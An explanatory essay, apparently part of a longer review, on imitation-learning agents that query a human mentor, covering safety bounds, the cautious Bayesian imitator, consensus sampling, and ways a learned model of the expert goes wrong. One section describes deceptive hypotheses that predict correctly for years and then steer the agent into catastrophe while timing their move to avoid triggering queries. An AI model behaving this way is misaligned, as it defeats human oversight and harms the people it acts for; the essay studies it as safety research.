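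Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections then contain no query, so the agent has to guess in each of them. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 per step, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, where catastrophes can't happen. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make if it is given the correct answer every time. A class of 1,024 candidate policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 10. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on the class's flexibility, is also sufficient if the situations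 come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

The algorithm asks the mentor at random steps and shifts weight towards the candidate policies that agree with her, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which she chose the action it is about to take, which limits how dangerous any single mistake can be. As the task gets longer, the total regret and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

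Regret and the share of steps that need a query may approach zero very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation and the task has T steps, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 1)) and the number of queries grows in proportion to T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With all constants set to 1, a million steps and n = 1 give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries. With n = 10, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 queries, and reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10^42 steps. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may do much better, but the theorem can't guarantee few mistakes and few queries over any realistic number of disputes with suppliers.

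A human mentor would also fit the assumptions poorly. Her policy must be fixed, so she can't change her mind or get tired, and the agent must know a class of policies that contains hers. Plaut and colleagues don't require her to be optimal, but their guarantee is only relative to her performance. If she would eventually sign a ruinous contract, an agent with zero regret may do so too.

The local generalization assumption concerns the situation more than the mentor, and whether it holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. If two settlements differ only by a clause that gives up all future claims, the assumption holds only if the measure treats them as far apart. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs to know only how far each situation is from earlier ones, not a full description of it. That is a weaker requirement, but novelty detectors did poorly enough in tests by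 Danesh and colleagues that one can't assume an agent will meet it.

### From survival to good results

An agent could avoid catastrophe in the supplier dispute and still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, shows that under similar assumptions, an agent with only one attempt can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Unlike SAGE, this result compares the situations the agent reaches with those the mentor would have reached from the same start, so it counts the full cost of a provoked lawsuit.

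The proof starts with any suitable algorithm that learns from seeing the correct answer at every step. The agent runs this algorithm but queries the expert at random steps and learns only from those answers. Having the agent also query in unfamiliar situations makes the algorithm safe in the sense of the earlier paper. The proof then shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns high reward without further changes.

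This is surprising, because avoiding catastrophe in one task doesn't ensure good results there. But the agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves the same way regardless of what they are, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization. The proof uses payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. An agent that does almost as well as the mentor on these payoffs must end up in much the same situations as she would, and take actions that are about as good.

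The guarantee for reward is weaker than the one for catastrophe. The average shortfall in reward per step approaches zero, but the total shortfall can keep growing. The agent also needs the mentor throughout the task, although less and less often.

### Delegating to a safe adviser

The agents discussed so far aim to do about as well as the expert, but the agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) can do better. At any step, it can delegate the choice of action to an adviser. Some actions are traps, which do damage the agent can never make up for. No algorithm can avoid traps in every possible environment, so the agent depends on delegation to learn which actions are safe.

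Kosoy's agent is Bayesian, like the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It considers a finite number of candidate environments, each with a finite number of states, and updates their probabilities as it learns. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Kosoy assumes that the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Under these assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, even if the adviser's results are mediocre.

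Under these assumptions, any action the adviser takes in a state must be safe there, so the agent can reject any candidate environment in which that action would be a trap. If the agent delegates often enough in the same state, it will see the adviser take the best action. It can then learn from the rewards which of the safe actions is best. For example, if the manager answers a supplier's threats sometimes by phone and sometimes by letter, for no good reason, the agent can treat both as safe, find out that phone calls work better, and always call.

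The finite number of states matters because the agent can eventually ask about all of them, and the regret bound grows in proportion to their number. But in a real dispute, situations rarely recur in exactly the same form. Computing the probabilities is also impractical unless the list of candidate environments is short.

With a human adviser, the assumption most likely to fail is that she takes only safe actions. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people approved most of the plainly dangerous commands. A manager who writes her own letters would probably be more careful than someone who only approves commands. But if she makes a dangerous choice even once, an agent that relies on this assumption will take it as proof that the action is safe.

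## How does a cautious Bayesian imitator decide when to query?

If an agent copies how often the expert makes each choice, it doesn't have to assume that she never makes a dangerous one. If the manager would accept a ruinous clause in one contract out of ten thousand, the agent should accept it no more often than that. Cohen and colleagues designed the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for this purpose. It keeps many weighted hypotheses about the expert's policy, takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and queries her the rest of the time.

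### The algorithm

For each request, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weight of every hypothesis in the usual Bayesian way, but only on requests that the manager decided.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and forms a top set. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.
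3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
4. With the probability left over, it queries the manager, who then decides the request.

The query probability is therefore 1 minus the sum of the lowest probabilities. Suppose a customer who was in hospital asks for a late refund, and the agent has three hypotheses about the manager:

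| Hypothesis | Weight | Refund | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.05, the strict hypothesis needs a weight of at least 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.05. Its weight is 0.1, so all three hypotheses are in the top set. The lowest probabilities they assign are 0.2 for a refund and 0.1 for a refusal, so the agent refunds with probability 0.2, refuses with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.7. With α = 0.2, the strict hypothesis would need a weight of 0.2, so it drops out. The lowest probability for a refund rises to 0.7, the lowest for a refusal stays at 0.1, and the query probability falls to 0.2.

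The manager's answers change the top set. If α is 0.05 and she approves the refund, the weights become about 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. The strict hypothesis drops out of the top set, and the query probability for the next such request is 0.2. If α is 0.2 and she refuses, the weights become 0.26, 0.39 and 0.35. The strict hypothesis returns to the top set, and the query probability rises to 0.7.

The imitator queries when its top hypotheses disagree, so an unpredictable manager isn't enough to make it query. If every hypothesis in the top set predicts that she approves 70% of requests that are one day late, the lowest probabilities for approval and refusal are 0.7 and 0.3. These add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a query, so the imitator never asks and approves 70% of these requests at random. This solves the problem of the two managers who take turns at the desk, though customers who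 are refused by chance may object.

The rule doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be or how burdensome a query would be, so it treats low-stakes and high-stakes decisions alike. A designer who is more worried about mistakes can only lower α, which makes the agent query more often about everything.

### The travel agent again

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on their simulated travel agent, who had three clients. Each client wanted every restaurant feature to appear with a certain probability, and quit once the recommendations were more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own. A client who always wanted a Michelin star quit after a single restaurant without one.

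Over 20 runs with α = 10^−14, the imitator averaged 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried the expert for roughly 4% of the recommendations. After 1,000 steps of one run, it was still very cautious. The hypotheses in the top set gave one possible recommendation to the second client probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator made that recommendation without querying with probability 0.11.

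The test conditions favoured the method, because the travel agent's true policy was among the 531,441 hypotheses and none of the others was designed to cause harm. Still, the test shows that an imitator this cautious can save most of the expert's time, at least in a simple task.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis has some positive prior weight w. The manager's policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so she may get tired or change her mind, as long as one of the hypotheses describes how.

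The guarantees that the imitator acts like the expert, though not the limit on queries, also depend on the true hypothesis staying in the top set. The chance that it stays there at every step is at least

1 − α/w.

The true hypothesis can drop out only if its weight falls below α. Its weight starts at w, and the inverse of the weight doesn't rise on average as evidence comes in, so the chance that the inverse ever climbs from 1/w to 1/α is at most α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, the true hypothesis has at least a 99.9% chance of never dropping out.

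A second theorem limits queries. If there are A possible actions, then

expected sum of (query probability)³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

The agent may keep querying forever, but less and less often. If it always queried with a probability of at least 1%, the sum of the cubed query probabilities would grow by at least a millionth at every step and eventually exceed any limit. The probabilities are cubed because Bayesian prediction theory limits the total squared error on the cases a learner observes, and this learner observes the expert only when it queries, which adds another factor of the query probability.

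The limit is extremely loose. Suppose the strict hypothesis about the manager is true, so w is 0.1, and α is 0.001. With two actions, the limit is about 500 billion queries. At a thousand requests a week, the imitator could ask about every request for about ten million years before exceeding it. For the travel agent, the limit is about 2 × 10^50, although the imitator queried on only 1.5% of steps. Cohen and colleagues think a better bound may be possible.

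A third theorem shows that the imitator's choices come to match the expert's. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to an action is at most the expert's probability of taking it. The gaps between these two probabilities, summed over all actions, equal the query probability, so they shrink as queries become rarer.

The last two theorems are about what happens in the world, so they also require that the customers and the manager respond to a decision the same way regardless of who made it. This assumption would fail if customers argued more with a machine, or if the manager paid less attention to the agent's queries than to her own cases.

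If this condition holds, it becomes hard to tell from the record of events whether the imitator or the expert has been deciding. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence the record would give on this question, on average. Over T steps, this divergence grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so the evidence per step approaches zero.

The final theorem limits the chance of a disaster that would have been unlikely under the expert. At any step, the imitator is no more likely than the expert to take a given action on its own, but it may also query her, and she might then choose that action. If the query probability is 10%, the action is at most 1.1 times as likely as if she made every decision. Over 20 steps with that query probability at each step, a disaster is at most 6.7 times as likely.

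The theorem is much weaker than this suggests, because a rare chain of events might involve far more queries than usual. Its upper limit approaches zero as the disaster becomes less likely under the expert, but only about as fast as 1 divided by the cube of a logarithm. For 20 steps and the refund numbers above, the theorem is informative only for events whose probability under the manager starts with more than 25,000 zeros after the decimal point.

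The guarantee is much stronger for actions the expert would never take. The true hypothesis gives such an action zero probability, so while that hypothesis is in the top set, the lowest probability in the set is also zero and the agent can't take the action by itself. With the refund numbers, the chance that the agent ever takes such an action is at most α/w, or 1%, however many requests it handles and however bad the action would be.

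### Hypotheses that predict well until a harmful moment

Some hypotheses might themselves be dangerous. If the set includes every program that computes a policy, it includes programs that plan and pursue goals. Such a program could predict the manager's decisions perfectly for years to gain posterior weight, then predict that she would sign a disastrous contract to make the agent sign it. Alignment researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimizer that another optimization process has selected.

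An agent that follows its single best hypothesis has no defence if that hypothesis turns out to be harmful. Averaging the hypotheses isn't safe either, because the harmful ones may hold most of the weight by then. In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2021), the paper's first author, argued that his imitator limits what such hypotheses can do. If the true hypothesis is in the top set and assigns zero probability to the manager signing, the lowest probability for signing in that set is zero, so the agent asks her. She declines, and every hypothesis that assigned probability one to her signing loses all its weight.

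Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of controlling what goals a trained model ends up with, first objected that Cohen had assumed this problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can still select a harmful model. Hubinger withdrew the objection and later praised the method for "ensuring that the true model always has to approve". He still thought most of the danger comes from how real training differs from Bayesian updating.

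### How many queries could they force?

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano asked how the number of queries depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. He described a difficult case with a deterministic expert, N hypotheses of which one is true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On every decision, a single hypothesis disagrees with the rest. Usually it is a false one, but on one decision it is the true one, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. The agent can't tell which decision that is, so it has to query on all of them.

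If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the number of queries is 1/w, as it nearly was for the shop with one excluded product. Christiano guessed that a correct hypothesis about a person has a prior weight w below 2^(−10^14), so 1/w would have about 30 trillion digits. Error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, but he saw no way to get such a bound here.

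Cohen agreed about this case and added that his own bound is worse. Because α has to be below w, the prior weight on the truth, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w. If w is ten times smaller, the bound is 10,000 times as high.

However, Cohen thought learning would normally go very differently. Most hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth are wrong about the expert, and her first few decisions would reveal this. If half the weight is on hypotheses that confidently predict the wrong answer, one query nearly doubles the weight of the truth. About 20 such queries would raise a weight of one in a million to a large one. The expert could make every decision during an initial period, and the guarantees would then apply with the improved weights.

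This early phase removes hypotheses that predict poorly but leaves harmful ones that predict well. The number of further queries depends on how many of these have enough weight to be in the top set, and on whether they go wrong at different times. One query exposes a thousand hypotheses that all predict a disastrous signature on the same day, but it may take a thousand queries if the predicted days all differ.

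Cohen expected many of the harmful hypotheses to choose the same moments to act, because some decisions matter far more than others. If they spread out, the early ones would use up the expert's patience, which would help the harmful hypotheses that remained, but each early one would lose its weight and gain nothing. Christiano replied that the most tempting moments are the worst ones to choose if the agent is sure to query then, so a competent program would look for a less obvious opportunity. He argued that if there were a billion such programs and the designer would tolerate only a billion queries, at least one program should be able to exploit an opportunity about as valuable as the billionth-best one.

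Cohen answered that the agent queries whenever a hypothesis in the top set departs from the truth, rather than saving its queries for the best opportunities, so the attempt fails no matter when it comes. Cohen is right as long as the designer never raises α to save queries. Christiano's argument is more worrying for a designer with a fixed query budget, who would have to raise α or stop answering once the budget ran out.

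### A better bound for a simpler case

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs fewer queries if harmful hypotheses have little prior weight. She assumed that there are two actions, that hypotheses are deterministic, and that the designer knows the true hypothesis has prior weight at least δ and all the harmful hypotheses together have at most ε. At the start, the agent discards every hypothesis with weight below δ. It later discards any that the expert's answers contradict.

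For each decision, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each of the two actions. It takes the action with the larger total if the lead is more than ε or the other total is zero, and otherwise queries the expert. The harmful hypotheses can shift the difference by at most ε, so when the lead is larger than ε, the harmless hypotheses alone would have chosen the same action.

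While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the agent queries only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer eliminates about half the total. The weight falls to about ε after about log(1/ε) queries. Each later query eliminates at least one hypothesis with weight at least δ, so the agent makes about ε/δ more. For ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/1,000,000, the total is about 10 + 1,000 queries, compared with a million in Christiano's difficult case.

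Kosoy's agent avoids these queries by acting even when other hypotheses outweigh the true one, so it sometimes does what the expert wouldn't. The sketch assumes that such mistakes are harmless if harmless hypotheses cause them. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. Earlier in the thread, she had pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from some harmless hypothesis. The sketch also assumes that asking never makes things worse, which she said people should question. In the dispute with the supplier, for example, a deadline might pass while the agent waits for the manager.

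Christiano accepted that this settled how many queries a Bayesian predictor needs when the human is deterministic. For humans whose decisions vary, he expected a bound of about ε²/δ². With the same numbers, that is a million again, so the reduction in queries would disappear.

### How much weight would harmful hypotheses have?

The number of queries in Kosoy's sketch depends mainly on the ratio ε/δ, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is at least 2^100, or about 10^30. If a hypothesis's prior weight halves with each bit of its length, a harmful program that is 100 bits shorter than the correct one starts with 2^100 times the weight. Models might be a trillion bits long, and Christiano would have been surprised if the lengths of the shortest harmful program and the shortest correct one differed by less than a tiny fraction of that.

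A harmful program could be shorter because it doesn't have to contain a description of the expert. According to Christiano, it could contain a better way of learning than the designer's prior and use that to infer more quickly what the expert is like.

Cohen's best guess was that harmful programs are longer. A harmful program has to compute the correct prediction and also decide when to give a false one. Removing the second part should leave a shorter program that is always correct. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out separately. A short program can generate a long one and run it, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of π. He added that if Cohen were right, the designer could use the shortest hypothesis and wouldn't need a cautious imitator. Cohen agreed and said he worked on the problem in case his guess was wrong.

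Kosoy hoped to remove harmful hypotheses' advantage by choosing a better prior. Part of a hypothesis's length specifies where the agent's observations occur in the world it describes. A harmful hypothesis might need less length for this, because a world in which someone has targeted the agent also explains why the agent faces such an important decision. Kosoy suggested a prior that barely penalizes the length of this part, so a harmful hypothesis would gain little from a shorter one. Christiano feared that harmful hypotheses could still gain an advantage from any flaw the designer had missed. Kosoy thought many flaws would help the true hypothesis about as much as the harmful ones.

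Nobody has settled this by argument, and an experiment would be hard to design because the question concerns the shortest programs that could predict a person. But the dispute is more about how often the agent must query to stay safe than about whether it can be safe. If α is well below w, the true hypothesis probably stays in the top set however much weight the harmful ones have. A ratio of 2^100 might, however, make the agent query so often that there is no point in having it.

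### Choosing α

The designer has to choose α without knowing w, and too high a value is dangerous. Koen Holtman gave an example with 10^10 hypotheses of equal prior weight that all make the same predictions until one harmful moment. With α = 10^−4, the top set holds only 10^4 of them. The algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. At that moment, the hypotheses in the top set can all agree on the harmful action, and the agent takes it without querying. With any α below 10^−10, the top set includes all the hypotheses, and the agent queries.

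Cohen had pointed out that wrong hypotheses eventually lose their weight, but Holtman showed that this may happen too late. Suppose the harmful action locks the manager out of the system. The imitator's later queries get no reply, so only hypotheses that predict she does nothing survive, and the imitator accurately copies her inactivity.

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they can't offer general guidance on estimating w. If the designer picks a very low α to be safe, the limit on queries rises with the cube of 1/α. The top set also gets larger, holding at most 1/α hypotheses, which is 20 for α = 0.05 but 100 trillion for the value in the travel-agent test.

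### Realizability and computation

With a human expert, realizability may fail no matter how low α is. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model of a person will never match her exactly. They think it plausible that if the best approximating hypothesis rarely causes a certain disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this. If no hypothesis fits the manager, her answers may still give one hypothesis nearly all the weight, and the agent would then stop asking.

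Kosoy hoped to relax the assumption with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis may describe only some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Christiano was unsure this would work. Kosoy also noted that the theorems cover only what a hypothesis predicts, so they don't protect against harm from the physical side effects of running a program.

Even if the set of hypotheses includes the true one, the imitator still has to run them. With a limit on how long each program may take, the imitator is computable in principle, but no existing computer could run it on all short programs. Christiano expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained neural network does. Keeping enough alternatives to catch harmful hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by ε/δ.

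An ensemble of neural networks is a substitute that takes less compute. Kosoy suggested training the networks from different random starting points, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily each one learns. Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and Vlad Mikulik similarly worried that all the models in the top set might make the same mistake. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. The driving ensemble had the same weakness, even though none of its members was trying to cause a crash. They agreed with each other when the car in front turned suddenly.

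### Later work

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use the cautious imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent. Their proposal keeps the realizability assumption and the earlier limit on queries. They say it is still an open question how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation. An ensemble might be a step towards this, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant alternatives.

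Kalai, Kalai and Zamir's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) drops both the prior and the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Its method takes k models, such as language models from different developers, and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a model chosen at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

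The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With s = 1 and R = 1, the method gives each output with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it and otherwise abstains, which is the cautious imitator's rule without the weights. If the three hypotheses about the manager were unweighted models, the method would refund with probability 0.2, refuse with probability 0.1 and abstain with probability 0.7. With s = 2, the probabilities would be 0.45, 0.2 and 0.35.

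Consensus sampling abstains whenever the safe models have little in common, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Two safe models could write equally good letters to the supplier and still give each other's exact wording a tiny probability. With s = 1, one malicious model can also make the method abstain every time. The cautious imitator would then query the expert, and her answers would reduce the weight of the hypothesis that caused the disagreement. Consensus sampling has no such step, so it would keep abstaining just as often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that identifies and excludes models that are unsafe for a particular task.

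## How can a wrong model of the expert go on being trusted?

An agent that queries only when it is unsure will never ask about an error it is confident in, so it can repeat the error indefinitely. The cautious imitator has the same weakness if every hypothesis in its top set makes the same mistake. This is a problem because an agent learning from an expert can become confident without good evidence.

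### Models that share a mistake

Suppose the refund agent uses an ensemble of five networks, all trained on the two hundred refunds the manager approved for damaged items. A customer sends a photograph of an espresso machine ruined by limescale. The manager considers limescale a sign of neglect and would refuse the refund. But the training data contains no example of her refusing a refund for a damaged item, so all five networks predict a refund with at least 97% confidence.

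An ensemble never compares a new case with its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble can reveal an unfamiliar case only if its networks disagree about it. If they have all converged on similar solutions, their predictions stay close together even when wrong.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports a test of ten networks trained to predict how a car's bumper beam moves in a crash. The test used five simulated crashes that weren't in the training data. A band of two standard deviations around the average prediction should contain the true value about 95% of the time. In one crash it did so only 5% of the time, because nine of the ten networks made almost identical predictions with the same bias. In three other crashes,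 the tenth network, which had trained badly, made predictions different enough from the others to widen the band and raise coverage to about 66%.

Combining models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't reliably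 select the correct answer.

If n models are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, their average is worth n/(1 + (n − 1) × r) independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, so the three are worth about 1.2 independent models. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for human forecasters, would be worth about 2.1. By a different calculation, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images were worth fewer than three independent voters.

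These tests used questions about the world rather than predictions of one person's decisions. Still, models with little data about the manager would probably rely on similar general ideas about refunds.

A novelty signal might catch the problem with the espresso machine if its distance measure is sensitive to limescale. Disagreement between predictions is sometimes enough. Monteiro and colleagues' dropout signal, for example, detected that the small grids were unfamiliar. To keep the members of an ensemble from sharing mistakes, designers usually make them more different, for example by giving them different data or architectures. This has limited effect because designers also want accurate members, and accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

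### False cues

More records would eventually include some cases of limescale. They help much less if the model has learned the wrong reason for the manager's decisions. Suppose the shop's software prints a return label as soon as she approves a refund, and the records show each request with any label printed for it. A model can then predict all her past decisions by checking for a label. But a new request never has a label, so the model predicts with near certainty that she would refuse a refund for a cracked kettle.

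This problem is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians.

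To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. The clones then needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did. In the video game Pong, the extra input made the clone better at predicting demonstrations it hadn't trained on but worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them. But it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

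A model that relies on a false cue can beat a better model in the usual test on held-out records, because the cue works in those records too. Its confidence will look well calibrated for the same reason. An ordinary ensemble won't help if all its members rely on the same cue. If the cue is a label that appears on the cracked kettles in the records, a novelty signal helps only if it flags a cracked kettle without a label as a new combination.

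A model can also learn a false cue because the cue correlates with something missing from its data. For example, the manager might call the hospital before she decides, and honest customers might write longer letters. A model trained on the letters but not the calls may learn that she approves long letters. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) similarly describes the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light.

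De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then query the expert where different subsets lead to the most different actions. One version of the refund model would use the label and another would ignore it. Their decisions would differ on every new kettle, so a single answer from the manager would expose the false cue. In two simple control tasks, this method identified the true causes with few queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in one task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards.

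Querying the expert didn't work in the three Atari games, but trying out the subsets and comparing their scores did. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate features. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one control task so that each number mixed several features, the results got worse.

Other remedies have different requirements. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, but the designer must know that the false cue is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) requires control over how each task starts, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human expert was looking. A shop could ask the manager to highlight the part of each request that determined the decision, though people can be wrong about their own reasons.

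Models of approval can also learn false cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which models that learned goals from human preferences learned false cues even from many comparisons.

### Mistaking its own decisions for the expert's

An agent can also create misleading evidence itself. Suppose the manager rings the hospital about every late return and approves only if the customer's story is true. The calls aren't in the records, but every customer she approved turned out to be honest. The agent can't tell whether the next customer is honest, so it approves the refund at random. If it then treats this approval as the manager's, it will conclude that the story is true and skip inspecting the camera.

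Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog, and the expert knows which is which. An agent that imitates the expert without this knowledge opens a box at random, then becomes certain that it will find the prize, because the expert always did. The correct probability is still one half, because the agent's choice, unlike the expert's, doesn't depend on where the prize is and so isn't evidence of its location.

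They also simulated an expert with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which machine is best. If it counts its own plays as the expert's, each play of machine 3 multiplies that machine's odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so the imitator becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best each time it plays it and loses.

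In three runs of 20 plays, this imitator settled on the wrong machine twice. A corrected imitator, which learned only from the payouts, was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run. Three runs only illustrate the problem, but the arithmetic shows why the first imitator can get stuck.

No signal based on the agent's confidence can detect that its model of the manager is wrong, because each decision the agent makes raises its confidence further. New cases also look less novel if the agent stores its own past cases with the manager's. For separate refund requests, the agent can learn from the manager's decisions alone, as the cautious imitator does.

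In the long dispute with the supplier, that isn't enough. Suppose the manager threatens to sue only when a lawyer has privately told her the case is strong. If the agent sends a threat itself, its model of her may treat that threat as evidence of a strong case and predict that she would now refuse to compromise. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the agent acts and the expert, who knows the hidden facts, says at each step what she would have done. This resembles DAgger, but here the agent needs the expert's answers because of the hidden facts, even if it has unlimited data and can represent her policy perfectly.

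Recordings of the expert generally can't replace this training, because they don't show what would have happened if the manager had sent the agent's message in the same dispute, with the same hidden facts. But the problem is small when the supplier's replies soon reveal how strong the case is.

Language models are exposed to this error because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) presents evidence that models recognize their own output if they have had further training after learning to predict text. Such a model might be able to discount its own words as evidence, but it won't necessarily do so.

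### Errors that nobody labels

A few lucky predictions can make an agent stop asking too soon. Suppose an agent correctly predicts the manager's answer on 85% of water-damage claims, and should query the manager unless it is at least 95% accurate. There is a 44% chance that its first five predictions are all correct. If the agent treats that record as its true accuracy, it stops asking and keeps getting 15% of the claims wrong, because it gets no more answers that could correct it.

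Saketos and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm without the pessimism about accuracy, on nine combinations of language model and question set. Across 100,000 questions, this version's extra cost was 2.5 to 25 times that of KL-PBD. When the number of questions rose tenfold, its extra cost also rose about tenfold, while KL-PBD's rose by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4. Early misjudgments were therefore still adding to this version's extra cost at about the same rate.

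KL-PBD's pessimistic estimate of accuracy takes many queries to rise. If all n reviewed answers at some level of confidence were right, the estimate for that level is e^(−c/n), where c is about 14 for 100,000 questions. The agent needs about 270 correct answers in a row to reach 95%. That is feasible for questions about kettles but not for questions about customers who were in hospital. The estimate also pools all questions at the same level of confidence. If few of them are about water damage, the agent can be wrong about water damage and still be right often enough overall to stop asking.

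The shop could instead have a second language model check the decisions the agent made alone. Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer. Random checks by the manager don't have this flaw, but they take up her time.

### When the expert changes her mind

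Even a correct model can become wrong. Suppose the kettle maker stops reimbursing the shop for cracked lids, and the manager starts to send replacements instead of refunds. The agent's two hundred recorded decisions still predict a refund. The kettles look the same, so a novelty signal stays low, and the members of an ensemble trained on the old decisions still agree with each other. If the agent estimates the approval rate from all its records, it would have to see 11 refusals before its estimate fell below 95%, but it sees none because it no longer asks the manager.

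If the agent used only the last 50 decisions, three refusals would be enough, but it would still have to see them. Letting old decisions expire by date solves this, because the agent's confidence then falls until it asks the expert again. But the agent also asks again about everything that hasn't changed, and it forgets rare cases it may need years later.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) tested what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that a person's behaviour is fixed. A simulated person moved around a small grid while still learning how it worked. The learner started by giving each of 25 possibilities for what she wanted a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, it still gave the correct one a probability barely above 4%. Her later demonstrations misled it less, because by then her behaviour had settled.

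When the learner assumed that the person was also learning, this solved most of the problem, even if the learner was wrong about how she learned. A change in her behaviour can even be informative. If the manager approves a refund for someone who claims to have been in hospital, then refuses the next such request after finding out that he lied, the change shows what she cares about better than a long series of approvals would.

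Giles and Chan studied only simulated people. Their learner also saw every change as it happened, whereas an agent that has stopped querying the expert does not.

### Choosing the plan with the highest score

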